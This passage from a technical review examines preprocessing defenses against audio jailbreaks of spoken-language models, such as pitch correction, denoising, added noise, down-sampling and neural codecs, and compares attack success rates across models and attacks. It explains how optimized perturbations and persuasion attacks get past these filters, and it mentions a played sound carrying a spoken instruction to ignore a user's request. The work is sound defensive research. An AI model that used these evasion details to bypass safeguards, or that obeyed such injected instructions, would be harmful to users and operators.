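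Part of the loss depends on when the service corrects the pitch. If it accepts audio sampled at 24 kHz and corrects the pitch before converting to 16 kHz, the limit during the edit is 12 kHz and the original survives up to about 7.6 kHz. Yeung and colleagues used only frequencies up to 6.2 kHz in every normalized recording, to allow for their shift. Using such a limit as a defense would make edited and unedited versions more alike by discarding the same range from both.

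Applying one pitch shift to the whole recording also fails when the edit varies within a sentence. The steepest intonation pattern in the benchmark by Cheng and colleagues divides the request into equal segments and raises them by 0, 4, 8 and 12 semitones. A steady 180 Hz voice becomes 180, 227, 286 and 360 Hz, with a median of about 255 Hz. Moving that median to 150 Hz gives segments at 106, 134, 168 and 212 Hz, which still rise by an octave. A processor could set every frame to 150 Hz, but the resulting monotone would lose the rise that marks a question. In Mandarin, where pitch distinguishes words, it could change what the speaker said.

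When an attacker combines edits, the order in which the processor corrects them matters. Suppose someone speeds up the 180 Hz voice by resampling, to 1.5 times the speed and 270 Hz. The processor can slow the tempo by a factor of 1.5, measure the pitch again, and lower it by 10.2 semitones to reach 150 Hz. If it instead takes all its measurements at the start and corrects the pitch by plain resampling, it will slow the speech too much. Lowering 270 Hz to 150 Hz by resampling makes the recording 1.8 times longer, so slowing it by the planned factor of 1.5 as well would leave the speech at little more than half its natural speed. Ghai and Sinha corrected the rate before the pitch, because changing the rate can slightly alter the pitch. Loudness is best measured after any noise removal, because noise adds to the measured level.

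Most people who use a voice assistant haven't edited their audio, so most corrections would alter speech that needed none. Leaving a recording alone if it is close enough to the target, say within 2 semitones, would reduce this problem but create a jump at the cutoff. With a target of 150 Hz, a voice at 168 Hz would pass unchanged and one at 169 Hz would drop to 150 Hz, so two nearly identical recordings would come out almost 2 semitones apart. Moving every voice only halfway to the target would alter speech less and avoid this jump, but it would leave half of the attacker's edit in place.

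### Evidence from speech recognition

Research on recognizing children's speech offers the closest large body of measurements. Children have higher voices and resonances than the adults whose recordings developers used to train most recognizers, and they usually speak more slowly. Making a child sound more like an adult therefore requires much the same processing as correcting an edited recording. These studies measure whether a recognizer gets the words right and don't directly test refusals.

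Ghai and Sinha trained a recognizer on adults reading strings of digits. It made errors on 0.43% of digits spoken by other adults and 11.37% of those spoken by 101 children. They then corrected the children's recordings in different combinations:

| Correction | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 11.37% |
| Speaking rate | 10.31% |
| Pitch | 9.64% |
| Speaking rate and pitch | 9.48% |
| Resonances | 2.95% |
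| Speaking rate and resonances | 2.37% |
| Pitch and resonances | 3.70% |
| Speaking rate, pitch and resonances | 3.55% |

Correcting the resonances removed about three quarters of the errors, far more than correcting pitch and rate together. Adding pitch correction to resonance correction raised the error rate from 2.95% to 3.70%, more than the 0.39-point margin of uncertainty. A further refinement of the procedure lowered the error rate with all three corrections to 2.25%, so they can work together, but simply applying one after another was not the best way to combine them. The same work, *Exploring the Effect of Differences in the Acoustic Correlates*, also reports the reverse test, in which adults spoke to a recognizer trained on children. Correcting resonances alone reduced the error rate from 13.28% to 4.22%, and adding pitch and rate correction lowered it only slightly more, to 4.04%.

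For a defense, this favors a pitch corrector that also adjusts the resonances, since ordinary pitch edits shift them too. Pitch correction alone still cut the error rate from 39.03% to 30.11% for recordings above 300 Hz, and from 6.54% to 6.02% for those below 250 Hz. Ghai and Sinha attribute the high error rate for high voices to the narrow low-frequency bands of the mel spectrogram. The overtones of a high voice are so far apart that these bands pick out individual overtones, which distorts the outline of the vowel. Audio language models that use a mel spectrogram receive the same kind of distorted input, although a larger network may learn to compensate for it.

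They tried several amounts of correction on each recording, rather than correcting to a fixed target, and kept the one that best fitted the recognizer's own models and a first draft of the transcript. This lowered the children's average pitch from 238 Hz to 191 Hz, about halfway to the adult average of 146 Hz. The best amount of correction for comprehension may therefore be smaller than the amount needed to make edited and plain recordings alike.

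Correction also seems to matter less once a recognizer has learned from varied voices. Yeung and colleagues adapted an adult recognizer to children's speech and then added their pitch-based shift. The error rate fell from 6.84% to 6.50% on one collection of recordings, which was not a significant change, and rose from 16.88% to 16.93% on another. Adding copies of the training recordings with the spectrum shifted by different amounts lowered the error rate on the first collection to 5.85%, and combining this with the pitch-based shift lowered it to 5.52%.

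Kutum, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Zero-Shot KWS for Children's Speech using Layer-Wise Features from SSL Models*, where they searched children's recordings for 30 keywords. A perfect search scores 1, and frequent false alarms push the score below zero. With no modification, the score was −1.91. Speeding up the recordings raised it to −1.52, while changing their pitch or resonances gave no significant improvement. Training on additional copies of adult speech, slowed to resemble children's, raised the score to −0.24.

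Current audio language models have learned from large and varied speech data, so correction may do little to help them understand edited requests. It could improve refusals more if refusal training used a narrower range of voices. Neither of these studies can test that possibility.

Kathania and colleagues avoided unreliable estimates in noise by applying the same correction to every recording. Using figures chosen on separate recordings, they lowered all children's voices by 20% and made the speech about 1.35 times faster. Each change reduced errors in every noise condition they tried. Together with training on noisy speech, which accounts for part of the improvement, the two changes cut the average error rate from 32.30% to 12.09% when the speech was 5 decibels stronger than the noise.

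A fixed correction like this would not work as a jailbreak defense, even if it works well for children. If a plain voice is at 180 Hz and its edited copy is at 227 Hz, lowering both by 20% gives 144 and 181 Hz, which are still 4 semitones apart. The processor has to measure each recording, and noise interferes with that measurement.

Resonances are harder to estimate in noise than pitch or speaking rate, but correcting them can still help. In *A Formant Modification Method for Improved ASR of Children's Speech*, Kathania, Kadiri and colleagues (2022) improved recognition more by modifying resonances directly than by adapting the speaking rate or using vocal-tract length normalization, which rescales the frequency axis to allow for a shorter or longer vocal tract. Combining all three methods reduced errors further, and modifying resonances also worked well on noisy speech.

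### The missing test of refusals

No published study appears to have tested whether a model refuses harmful spoken requests more often after software corrects their speed and pitch. Three benchmarks of edited requests evaluated defenses, but none of those defenses corrected the edits. Cheng and colleagues played a spoken instruction to refuse harmful requests before each recording. Peng and colleagues tried safety prompts and filters on the model's answers. The best prompt lowered the average attack success rate by 19.6 percentage points, and the best filter lowered it by 18.0. Feng and colleagues tested a classifier and a defensive prompt. Their review of earlier defenses that alter the sound covers adding noise and inserting patterns into the spectrogram, but not correcting pitch or speed.

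*Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) reports the most closely related experiment, which tested optimized perturbations. Changing the sampling rate by factors between 0.4 and 1.4 stopped every attack that had been played aloud and recorded on a phone, but the original digital versions still worked after some of the changes. Like other successes against optimized perturbations, this result is weak evidence about recordings that someone has only sped up.

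A direct test would be fairly simple to run. Researchers would record several hundred harmful requests and as many harmless ones, spoken plainly by people with a wide range of voices. They would make edited copies with known settings, including tempo changes, speed changes by resampling, pitch shifts, rising intonation and partial changes in volume. The model would then receive every plain and edited recording both with and without correction. The share of the possible gain that the processor achieves would be

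recovered share = (edited − corrected) / (edited − plain)

where each term is an attack success rate over the same number of attempts. If a corrector removed 10 of the 15.2 points that edits added in the tests by Feng and colleagues, its share would be about two thirds.

Running the corrector on unedited recordings would show whether its artifacts weaken refusals or make the model refuse harmless requests. The researchers should also reverse some edits using the exact settings that produced them. If this restores refusals and the automatic corrector does not, the corrector's estimates of those settings are wrong. If neither does, the edit has destroyed information or the processing has left traces that affect the model. The researchers should also check transcripts of the corrected speech and count outright refusals separately from confused replies.

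Whether the experiment could detect any effect would depend largely on the model tested. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, single edits added 2.4 points for GPT-4o-Audio, or about six of 246 questions, so even a perfect corrector would have changed too few answers to measure reliably. Audio Flamingo 3, with its 40-point increase, would give a much clearer result.

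## Removing noise, narrowing the band and adding noise

Software can undo a change of speed, pitch or loudness by measuring one property and resetting it. Noise can't be removed this way because it varies across frequencies and over time, and it overlaps the speech. Denoising software therefore has to estimate in detail which parts of the sound to remove. Smoothing and down-sampling need no such estimate because they weaken the highest frequencies, whether those contain speech or noise. Adding random noise removes nothing, but it can disrupt a pattern too faint for people to notice. Nearly all tests of how these methods affect refusals use optimized perturbations rather than audible background noise.

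### Spectral gating and speech enhancement

Spectral gating turns down the parts of a spectrogram that are no louder than the background. *Can audio recordings be used to detect leaks and coughs* (2025), a medical study, sets out the steps in noisereduce, a Python package that two of the jailbreak studies below also use. The software takes a recording and a clip of background noise and computes a spectrogram of each. From the noise clip it works out a threshold for each frequency. It then builds a mask, a grid with one multiplier for each cell of the recording's spectrogram. The multiplier is 1 where the sound exceeds the threshold and smaller where it does not. The software smooths the mask over time and frequency, so that neighboring cells don't switch on and off abruptly, and applies it:

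cleaned cell = multiplier × original cell

Finally, it converts the cleaned spectrogram back into sound.

Suppose the noise around 3,000 Hz averages −60 decibels and the threshold is 6 decibels higher, at −54. The software leaves a vowel at −40 decibels unchanged but sharply reduces a hiss at −58 in a pause. A fan might produce a louder hum of −45 decibels around 200 Hz. With a separate threshold of −39 there, the software can suppress the hum without deleting quiet consonants at 3,000 Hz.

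An older method, spectral subtraction, removes the same estimated amount of noise from every time frame. *High-Fidelity Noise Reduction with Differentiable Signal Processing* (2023), a study of audio restoration, prefers gating because subtraction tends to leave "musical noise", brief artificial tones. But in the medical recordings, gating removed too little of the background, while a form of subtraction removed too much of the wanted sound. In *2-Dimensional spectral gating for denoising bioacoustics recordings*, Boussard, Teng and colleagues (2026) improved noisereduce on bird and marine mammal calls by using the fact that most animal sounds have structure across several frequencies at once. Overtones give voiced speech such structure too, but their tests did not include speech.

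A voice service rarely has a separate clip of the caller's background noise. It can estimate the noise from pauses, or from the average of the whole recording. The average works if the recording is long and the noise is steady, because the noise is then the only sound present throughout. In a three-second request with few pauses, the average contains a lot of speech, and a threshold based on it may delete quiet speech sounds.

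Gating also cannot separate two sounds that share a cell. If a vowel has a strength of 0.5 in a cell and an optimized perturbation adds 0.001, which is 54 decibels weaker, a multiplier of 1 keeps both. Gating can remove noise from pauses and from frequencies the voice isn't using, but it leaves the part of the perturbation that shares cells with the vowel.

Learned speech enhancement replaces the threshold with a neural network. Developers mix clean speech with recorded noise and train the network to recover the clean speech. Many of these networks produce a mask, like gating. If speech contributes 0.6 to a cell and noise contributes 0.2, the ideal multiplier is 0.75. Because the network has learned to distinguish speech from noise, it can turn down a car horn that gating would keep because it is loud. It may still let a second voice through, since that is also speech. The denoising tests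 described below used spectral gating or an unspecified method, so they don't show how many refusals learned enhancement would recover.

### Smoothing and down-sampling

Local smoothing replaces each sample with the average of a few neighboring samples. Fast fluctuations cancel out and slow ones survive, so the effect is that of a low-pass filter, which weakens high frequencies. Averaging two neighboring samples multiplies a tone of frequency f by

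cos(π · f / sampling rate)

At 16,000 samples per second, a 1,000 Hz tone keeps 98% of its strength, a 4,000 Hz tone 71%, a 6,000 Hz tone 38% and an 8,000 Hz tone none.

Down-sampling followed by up-sampling has a sharper cutoff. Converting a 16 kHz recording to, say, 14 kHz and back removes everything above 7 kHz. This is a small loss for the model, because only about the top six bands of a 128-band mel spectrogram lie above that frequency.

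Neither method requires identifying what counts as noise. Both can work as defenses if the perturbation depends on high frequencies more than the words do. This is plausible because an attacker's optimization uses any frequency that helps, including those where speech is weak. But a perturbation concentrated at 2,000 Hz would pass through both filters almost unchanged.

### Drowning a perturbation in random noise

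The tiny changes in an optimized perturbation all push the model toward the same answer. Random noise of equal strength pushes in no particular direction, and speech encoders tolerate it fairly well. Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024), in *SpeechGuard*, therefore proposed adding white noise, which has equal energy at all frequencies, to every incoming recording. They expected it to drown the perturbation but leave the speech intelligible. The signal-to-noise ratio gives the amount in decibels:

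signal-to-noise ratio = 10 · log₁₀(Σxᵢ² / Σnᵢ²)

Here xᵢ are the samples of the recording and nᵢ are the samples of the noise. A lower ratio means more noise. The speech has 1,000 times the amplitude of the noise at 60 decibels and about 16 times at 24 decibels.

Peri and colleagues had 15 people read 180 harmful questions, which gave 360 recordings at two sampling rates. They tested models they had built at Amazon from a speech encoder and a language model, either Flan-T5 or Mistral. They computed a separate perturbation for each recording that a model had handled safely. An attack counted as successful only if the language model Claude 2.1 judged the answer both unsafe and relevant.

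| Model | Attack alone | Noise at 60 dB | 48 dB | 30 dB | 24 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 90.3% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Flan-T5, first trained on transcription | 90.9% | 8.1% | 4.4% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| Mistral, first trained on transcription | 93.8% | 2.9% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| The same, with extra safety training on text | 93.9% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

Noise added 60 decibels below the speech stopped more than nine in ten successful attacks, even though it was only slightly stronger than the perturbations, which averaged 62 to 68 decibels below the speech. This is more likely because the perturbations only just worked than because the noise drowned them out. Peri and colleagues stopped optimizing as soon as a model gave a harmful answer, which would leave many attacks so close to failure that a small change in any direction would undo them.

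A more determined attacker would design the attack to withstand more distortion. *AudioJailbreak* (2025), not to be confused with the similarly named benchmark by Song and colleagues, describes an attack on Qwen2-Audio that still succeeded more than 20% of the time after added white noise, MP3 compression or AAC compression. Noise reduced the success rate the most.

Added noise can also weaken refusals by itself. Peri and colleagues played originally safe recordings three times at each level of random noise and counted a recording if any of the three answers was harmful. On their own models, 0.3% to 7.3% of recordings produced a harmful answer. On SpeechGPT, 20.3% did at 30 decibels and 22.2% did at 60, where the noise is much fainter. Because the fainter noise produced slightly more harmful answers, some of them may reflect having three attempts rather than the noise. Peri and colleagues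 did not report three attempts without noise, which would have tested this. The noise itself may also have caused some of the harmful answers among the roughly 2% of attacks that survived the strongest noise in the table.

Other models reacted differently. *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) added random noise to otherwise plain requests and got no harmful answers from Qwen2-Audio or LLaMA-Omni. Developers who want to use noise as a defense should therefore test it on plain harmful requests as well as attacked ones.

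### Four models and six attacks

*ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared added noise, smoothing and down-sampling on the same attacks, as baselines for its own defense. A synthetic voice read 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, on a scale where the largest sample value is 1. Smoothing used a window of two samples, and down-sampling converted the audio from 16 to 14 kHz and back.

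Because the noise had a fixed strength, its effect depended on how loud the recording was. The signal-to-noise ratio is 20 decibels for speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1, but only 6 decibels for speech at 0.02. A processor that adds noise this way should normalize loudness first, or quiet speakers will get far more noise relative to their speech than loud ones.

Three of the six attacks change the sound. AdvWave appends about 2.8 seconds of optimized noise to the request. AdvWave-P spreads a perturbation over the request itself, without changing any sample by more than 0.03. The third puts the same optimized sound before every request, a method from *I am bad* (Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025). This prefix was optimized on 100 requests, and the test used the other 420.

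The remaining attacks change the wording or the context. In PAIR-Audio, a language model keeps rewriting a request in response to the target's answers. PAP-Audio consists of 145 requests that use persuasion techniques. The in-context attack puts typed examples of harmful questions and answers before the spoken request.

The attackers did not know about the processing in this test. The table gives the attack success rate averaged over the four models:

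| Attack | No processing | Added noise | Smoothing | Down-sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvWave | 53.5% | 15.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| AdvWave-P | 68.5% | 22.4% | 36.9% | 41.3% |
| Optimized prefix | 29.3% | 15.4% | 20.5% | 11.1% |
| PAIR-Audio | 39.1% | 35.5% | 34.1% | 35.9% |
| In-context attack | 18.3% | 21.2% | 17.7% | 17.5% |
| PAP-Audio | 41.2% | 42.9% | 42.8% | 42.6% |
| All six | 41.6% | 25.4% | 28.4% | 28.3% |

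The bottom row combines two very different results. For attacks that change the sound, the average rate fell from 50.4% to 17.6% with noise, 25.3% with smoothing and 24.6% with down-sampling. For attacks that change the words or the context, the average barely changed, going from 32.9% to 33.2%, 31.5% and 32.0% respectively. The same processors would have looked better in an evaluation with more optimized attacks and worse in one with more attacks that rely on persuasive wording.

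The rise for persuasive wording is too small to mean much. With 145 prompts, chance alone typically moves the rate on one model by about four percentage points, and Jin and colleagues ran each test only once.

The averages also hide large differences between models:

| Model and processing | AdvWave | AdvWave-P | Optimized prefix | PAIR-Audio | In-context | PAP-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
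| Qwen2-Audio, none | 86.4% | 80.8% | 54.3% | 45.0% | 1.2% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio, noise | 3.7% | 13.6% | 18.1% | 40.4% | 0.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2-Audio, smoothing | 7.1% | 29.2% | 46.7% | 40.6% | 1.0% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio, down-sampling | 10.6% | 34.8% | 8.6% | 43.9% | 1.2% | 45.5% |
| LLaMA-Omni, none | 78.1% | 79.0% | 26.9% | 40.9% | 29.0% | 35.2% |
| LLaMA-Omni, noise | 54.8% | 54.6% | 20.7% | 36.2% | 28.5% | 34.5% |
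| LLaMA-Omni, smoothing | 56.5% | 53.8% | 22.6% | 39.7% | 29.8% | 32.4% |
| LLaMA-Omni, down-sampling | 54.2% | 53.5% | 21.2% | 41.3% | 28.5% | 35.2% |
| Lyra-Base, none | 23.1% | 83.8% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 42.7% | 4.1% |
| Lyra-Base, noise | 0.2% | 16.2% | 5.5% | 5.4% | 55.2% | 3.5% |
| Lyra-Base, smoothing | 8.9% | 54.6% | 10.7% | 10.1% | 40.0% | 4.1% |
| Lyra-Base, down-sampling | 12.1% | 65.0% | 13.6% | 10.3% | 40.0% | 4.1% |
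| Qwen2.5-Omni, none | 26.4% | 30.4% | 26.0% | 60.4% | 0.2% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, noise | 1.4% | 5.2% | 17.4% | 59.8% | 0.2% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, smoothing | 1.2% | 9.8% | 1.9% | 46.2% | 0.2% | 84.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, down-sampling | 9.2% | 12.1% | 1.2% | 48.2% | 0.2% | 85.5% |

Adding noise cut AdvWave's success rate on Qwen2-Audio from 86.4% to 3.7%, but LLaMA-Omni still gave harmful answers to 54.8% of requests after the same treatment. On LLaMA-Omni, all three methods left the success rates of both AdvWave attacks between 53.5% and 56.5%. Such similar results would be unlikely if each method damaged the perturbations in its own way.

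The evidence suggests that LLaMA-Omni would answer fewer than half of these requests without a working perturbation. The processed prefix attack succeeded on only 21% to 23%, and Djanibekov and colleagues got no harmful answers from LLaMA-Omni to plain speech, though they used different questions and a different judge. Jin and colleagues report no rates for plain recordings, so it is impossible to say what share of the lost refusals the processing recovered.

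No method was best for every model and attack. Down-sampling reduced the prefix attack's success rate on Qwen2-Audio from 54.3% to 8.6%, while smoothing reduced it only to 46.7%. Against AdvWave-P on Lyra-Base, adding noise reduced the success rate to 16.2%, while down-sampling left it at 65.0%. A designer who tests only one model could easily choose a method that works poorly on another.

Processing sometimes coincided with more harmful answers. With added noise, the in-context attack's success rate on Lyra-Base rose from 42.7% to 55.2%, about 65 more of the 520 requests. The typed examples reached the model intact, so noise in the spoken part may have given them more influence. Smoothing and down-sampling lowered PAIR-Audio's success rate on Qwen2.5-Omni by 12 to 14 points, although they did not change the words. PAIR-Audio revises a request until it works, so some of its successes may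 be as fragile as an optimized perturbation.

### What denoising recovered

Djanibekov and colleagues applied noisereduce to attacks on Qwen2-Audio. They generated synthetic speech for 246 harmful questions, each in three voices, and optimized a perturbation for each recording. Denoising reduced the attack success rate, the share of recordings that drew a harmful answer, from 79.5% to 0.8%, or about six of the 738 recordings.

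Adding white noise at about 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10 times the largest sample value reduced the attack success rate to 2.4%, 1.4% and 4.1%, respectively. The strongest noise was the least effective of the three.

These figures may be too favorable. The judge was a program that counted an answer as safe unless it contained a phrase such as "Sure" or "Here's the". Djanibekov and colleagues acknowledge that it can count irrelevant or meaningless output as a successful defense. This is a bigger concern for the stronger noise, which badly damaged the model's accuracy in transcribing ordinary speech, than for denoising, which reduced it only slightly.

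Denoising might restore refusals by removing enough of the perturbation to make harmful words recognizable again. When the speech recognizer Whisper transcribed the attacked recordings, it was especially likely to get harmful words wrong, in one case turning "bomb" into "van". Qwen2-Audio's encoder comes from Whisper, so the perturbation may partly hide the word that would have triggered a refusal.

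Gupta and colleagues got a much weaker result on SALMONN-7B. They typed the harmful requests and accompanied them with an optimized sound, such as a piece of music or a child asking about the highest mountain in the world. They tested nine such sounds with 60 requests for hateful content, and the average attack success rate was 30.0%. Denoising lowered it to 20.6%, while a band-pass filter, which removes frequencies outside a chosen range, left it almost unchanged at 31.5%. Playing the sounds through a speaker and recording them on a phone exposed them to ordinary room acoustics and equipment, which lowered the rate to 12.8%.

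Results varied widely between sounds. Denoising cut the effectiveness of one music recording from 40.0% to 11.7%, but hardly affected the mountain question, which went from 33.3% to 31.6%. One sound became more effective, rising from 25.0% to 30.0%. The band-pass filter raised the mountain question's effectiveness to 50.0%.

Faint perturbations were also not consistently easier to remove. Gupta and colleagues made a version of each recording in which no sample changed by more than 0.001. For the mountain question, denoising lowered this faint version by 28.3 points and the unrestricted one by 1.7. For the music, it lowered the faint version by 6.7 points and the unrestricted one by 28.3. With only 60 requests per sound, differences of a few points could be chance, but the gaps between the faint and unrestricted versions are much larger.

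Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues tested spectral gating at several strengths in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*. Their experiment forced Qwen2-Audio to output a chosen phrase, "Hey Qwen", and did not test refusals. They optimized a four-second sound with no speech, ran the model with ten random seeds and counted exact matches.

| Strength of gating | Original digital sound | Played aloud and re-recorded |
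|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 100% | 70% | 0% |

At full strength, gating stopped the re-recorded sound every time, but the original sound still worked in seven runs out of ten. Lower strengths had no effect on either. At 75% strength, the software leaves a quarter of the amplitude in the cells it turns down, a reduction of only 12 decibels.

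The original sound also survived the milder sampling-rate changes described earlier, by factors of 0.8 and 1.2. Sadasivan and colleagues had optimized it under random shifts in time, added noise and missing frequency bands so that it would work when played in a room. They had not optimized it for gating, but a sound that still works with some of its frequencies missing probably doesn't depend on every cell that gating removes.

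Djanibekov and colleagues did not include such changes when optimizing their attacks, which may explain why the same package stopped nearly all of them. The two experiments also measured different outcomes, so the comparison is loose. Still, a denoiser's success against perturbations that barely work is poor evidence about how it would perform against perturbations optimized to survive such changes.

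### Crowds, machines and music

A processor can break an optimized perturbation with a change too small to affect the words, but no small change to the samples will make crowd noise stop sounding like a crowd. If crowd noise weakens refusal, a recording of another crowd would probably have much the same effect.

Adding faint random noise does almost nothing against background sounds such as a crowd. If the crowd is 10 decibels quieter than the speaker, it has a tenth of the speech energy. White noise 24 decibels below the speech adds another 0.4%, which raises the total from 10% to 10.4% and leaves the crowd as audible as before. Noise loud enough to mask the crowd would also mask much of the speech. Smoothing and down-sampling do little more, because most of the energy in voices, engines and music lies well below 7 kHz.

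Denoising is the only one of these methods that could bring such a recording closer to plain speech. It should work best on noise from a fan or an engine, which stays fairly constant in each frequency band, so a threshold can follow it. Music and chatter vary more, and their loud moments rise above the threshold. Chatter also consists of voices, so even a learned enhancer may keep the wrong one instead of the user's.

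As with other edits, the possible gain from removing noise depends heavily on the model. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, crowd noise raised the attack success rate on explicit questions by 16.1 points for SALMONN-7B and 27.6 for SALMONN-13B, and machine noise raised it by 20.3 and 28.6. Neither kind of noise added more than 4.4 points on the other seven models. Removing noise could recover less on implicit questions, where the increases were 5.6 to 9.2 points on the two SALMONN models.

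On Qwen2-Audio, both kinds of noise lowered the rate, so there was no increase for a denoiser to reverse. Yet researchers have tested added noise and denoising most often on this model, and all their large gains there come from tests with optimized perturbations.

The SALMONN results also count against adding noise as a general defense. If the sound of machinery makes a model answer harmful requests more often, white noise might do the same. On such a model, adding noise to protect against optimized perturbations could make plainly spoken harmful requests more likely to succeed.

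No published study appears to have mixed harmful spoken requests with crowd noise or music, denoised them and counted the refusals. Cheng and colleagues and Feng and colleagues both added noise to spoken requests but did not test removing it. Researchers could test denoising in the way proposed above for speed and pitch correction, using recordings mixed with crowd noise, machinery and music at several signal-to-noise ratios. SALMONN-13B would be more informative to test than Qwen2-Audio, since crowd noise reduced its refusals far more.

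## Rebuilding the speech with codecs, vocoders and synthetic voices

Filters, denoisers and added noise all alter the original waveform. Re-synthesis instead reduces the speech to a compact description and generates a new waveform from it. Anything the description leaves out cannot reach the model, whether it is an optimized perturbation, an accent or a tone of panic. The methods differ in how much they leave out:

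| Method | What it keeps | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| MP3 or AAC | The audible parts of each frequency band | Nearly the same recording |
| Neural audio codec | Codes from fixed, learned lists | A close copy in the same voice |
| Spectrogram and vocoder | Energy over time and frequency | A new waveform in the same voice |
| Diffusion purification | Whatever stands out above added noise | Speech generated to fit the noisy recording |
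| Voice or accent conversion | The speech sounds, and often their timing and melody | The same sentence in another voice |
| Transcription | The words | Text, or the text read by a synthetic voice |

The order is approximate, since a codec at a very low bit rate can lose more than mild diffusion does.

### MP3 and AAC compression

MP3 and AAC rely on masking, in which a loud sound makes a fainter one at a similar frequency inaudible. The encoder splits the recording into frequency bands and estimates how much error each band can contain before listeners would notice. It then stores each band with just enough precision to keep the error below that level, and the decoder rebuilds the waveform. This process preserves a recording's high pitch or background crowd noise because listeners would notice if either changed.

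Compression is a possible defense only against faint optimized perturbations. An attacker who keeps a perturbation below the masking threshold so that people can't hear it puts it where the encoder stores the least detail. A perturbation loud enough to hear is more likely to survive compression.

*AudioJailbreak* tested MP3, AAC and added noise against two kinds of attacker. The first wants harmful answers to their own requests. All three methods weakened this attack, but its success rate stayed at or above the 20% mentioned earlier. That rate counts a request as a success if any of ten attempts drew a harmful answer. The paper suggests that a weakened perturbation can still change the answer because the model has so many possible inputs and outputs.

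The second attacker disrupts someone else's session by playing a sound just after that person's request to make the assistant reply with a rude refusal. This attack still worked more than 90% of the time after each kind of processing. It draws out no harmful information, so the figure doesn't measure how often the assistant fails to refuse harmful requests. In some versions, the sound contains a spoken instruction to ignore the earlier request, and some of these recordings worked even without a perturbation. Compression could not have stopped those recordings because it preserves spoken words.

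### Neural codecs

A neural audio codec passes each short frame of sound through an encoder network, which produces a list of numbers. Many codecs then apply residual vector quantization. The software finds the closest match to those numbers in a learned list called a codebook, subtracts it, and approximates the remainder with the next codebook:

entryₖ = the entry in codebook k closest to remainderₖ

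remainderₖ₊₁ = remainderₖ − entryₖ

The decoder adds up the chosen entries and generates a waveform from the total.

An example with single numbers shows how this can erase a perturbation. Suppose the first codebook contains 0, 4 and 8, and the second contains −1, 0 and 1. An encoder output of 7.3 becomes 8 − 1 = 7. If a perturbation raises the output to 7.4, the result is still 7. Adding codebooks makes the result more accurate, until it also reproduces the difference between 7.3 and 7.4.

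Rounding can also magnify a small change. An output of 5.9 is closest to 4 and becomes 4 + 1 = 5, while 6.1 is closest to 8 and becomes 8 − 1 = 7. The difference grows from 0.2 to 2. A codec therefore makes most slightly different recordings more alike, but not necessarily all of them.

Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, measured the effect on two speech recognizers, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. They computed perturbations that changed no sample by more than 0.001 of full scale and aimed only to cause transcription errors. They then compressed and rebuilt 1,000 attacked recordings. The table shows the word error rates:

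| Recording | Whisper | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.25% | 3.94% |
| Attack, no processing | 38.46% | 10.06% |
| Attack, MP3 at 8 kbps | 19.59% | 17.51% |
| Attack, Opus at 4.5 kbps | 19.22% | 16.66% |
| Attack, EnCodec at 4.5 kbps | 10.53% | 5.67% |
| Attack, DAC at 4.5 kbps | 11.07% | 6.28% |
| Attack, Mimi at 4.4 kbps | 8.94% | 5.17% |

The neural codecs EnCodec, DAC and Mimi each removed most of the extra errors that the attack caused. MP3 and Opus (a conventional format common in internet calls) halved Whisper's errors but left wav2vec 2.0 with more errors than the attack alone did, because they damage the speech itself at such low bit rates. Neural codecs learn their codebooks from recorded sound, so they can use the same few bits for patterns that matter in speech.

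An intermediate number of codebooks worked best, because the copy lost too much speech with few codebooks and kept more of the perturbation with many. However, Prescott and colleagues found that this advantage largely disappeared when they optimized the attack with the codec in place.

The closest test on an audio language model used EnCodec. Sadasivan and colleagues took the sound that made Qwen2-Audio output "Hey Qwen" and passed both the original file and a version re-recorded on a phone through the codec at five bit rates, with ten runs of each version per rate. At 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 kbps, neither version produced the phrase in any run. At 24 kbps, the original produced it in five runs and the re-recorded version in none.

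EnCodec uses 0.75 kbps per codebook, so these rates correspond to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 codebooks. The attack worked again only with 32, which would fit with the last codebooks preserving the fine detail that a perturbation depends on. The codec was also more effective against this sound than spectral gating.

This result is strong, but the test was narrow. It used one sound and one target phrase, included no harmful request for the model to refuse, and did not optimize the sound to survive a codec. Attackers can prepare for a codec, as the title of *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) indicates.

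Some audio language models already convert speech into a fixed set of codes before interpreting it, but they can still be jailbroken. *AudioJailbreak* tested attacks computed on eight other models against two that work this way, SpeechGPT and ICHIGO. Depending on the model used to compute the attack, at least one of ten attempts succeeded for 9% to 21% of requests to SpeechGPT and 15% to 37% of requests to ICHIGO.

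A codec should have almost no effect on ordinary edits such as pitch shifts, because it is designed to reproduce the recording it receives. A voice raised by 4 semitones comes out 4 semitones too high.

### Spectrograms and vocoders

A vocoder is a program, now usually a neural network, that generates a waveform from a description of speech. To normalize a spoken request, software computes its mel spectrogram, discards the original waveform, and uses the vocoder to generate a new one. The spectrogram records the energy in each frequency band but not the phase, so the vocoder has to generate phases that fit.

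This removes any perturbation that depends on exact phase. But many audio language models begin by computing a mel spectrogram themselves. Write M for that computation and V for a good vocoder:

M(V(M(x))) ≈ M(x)

If the processor uses the same bands and time steps as the model, the model receives almost the same numbers as before, including any perturbation. The processor can help only if its spectrogram is coarser than the model's or if the vocoder makes mistakes, which also affect ordinary speech. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* that one existing purification method produces lower-quality sound because it relies on a vocoder.

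Pitch, speed and accent are all visible in a spectrogram, so the vocoder reproduces them.

### Diffusion purification

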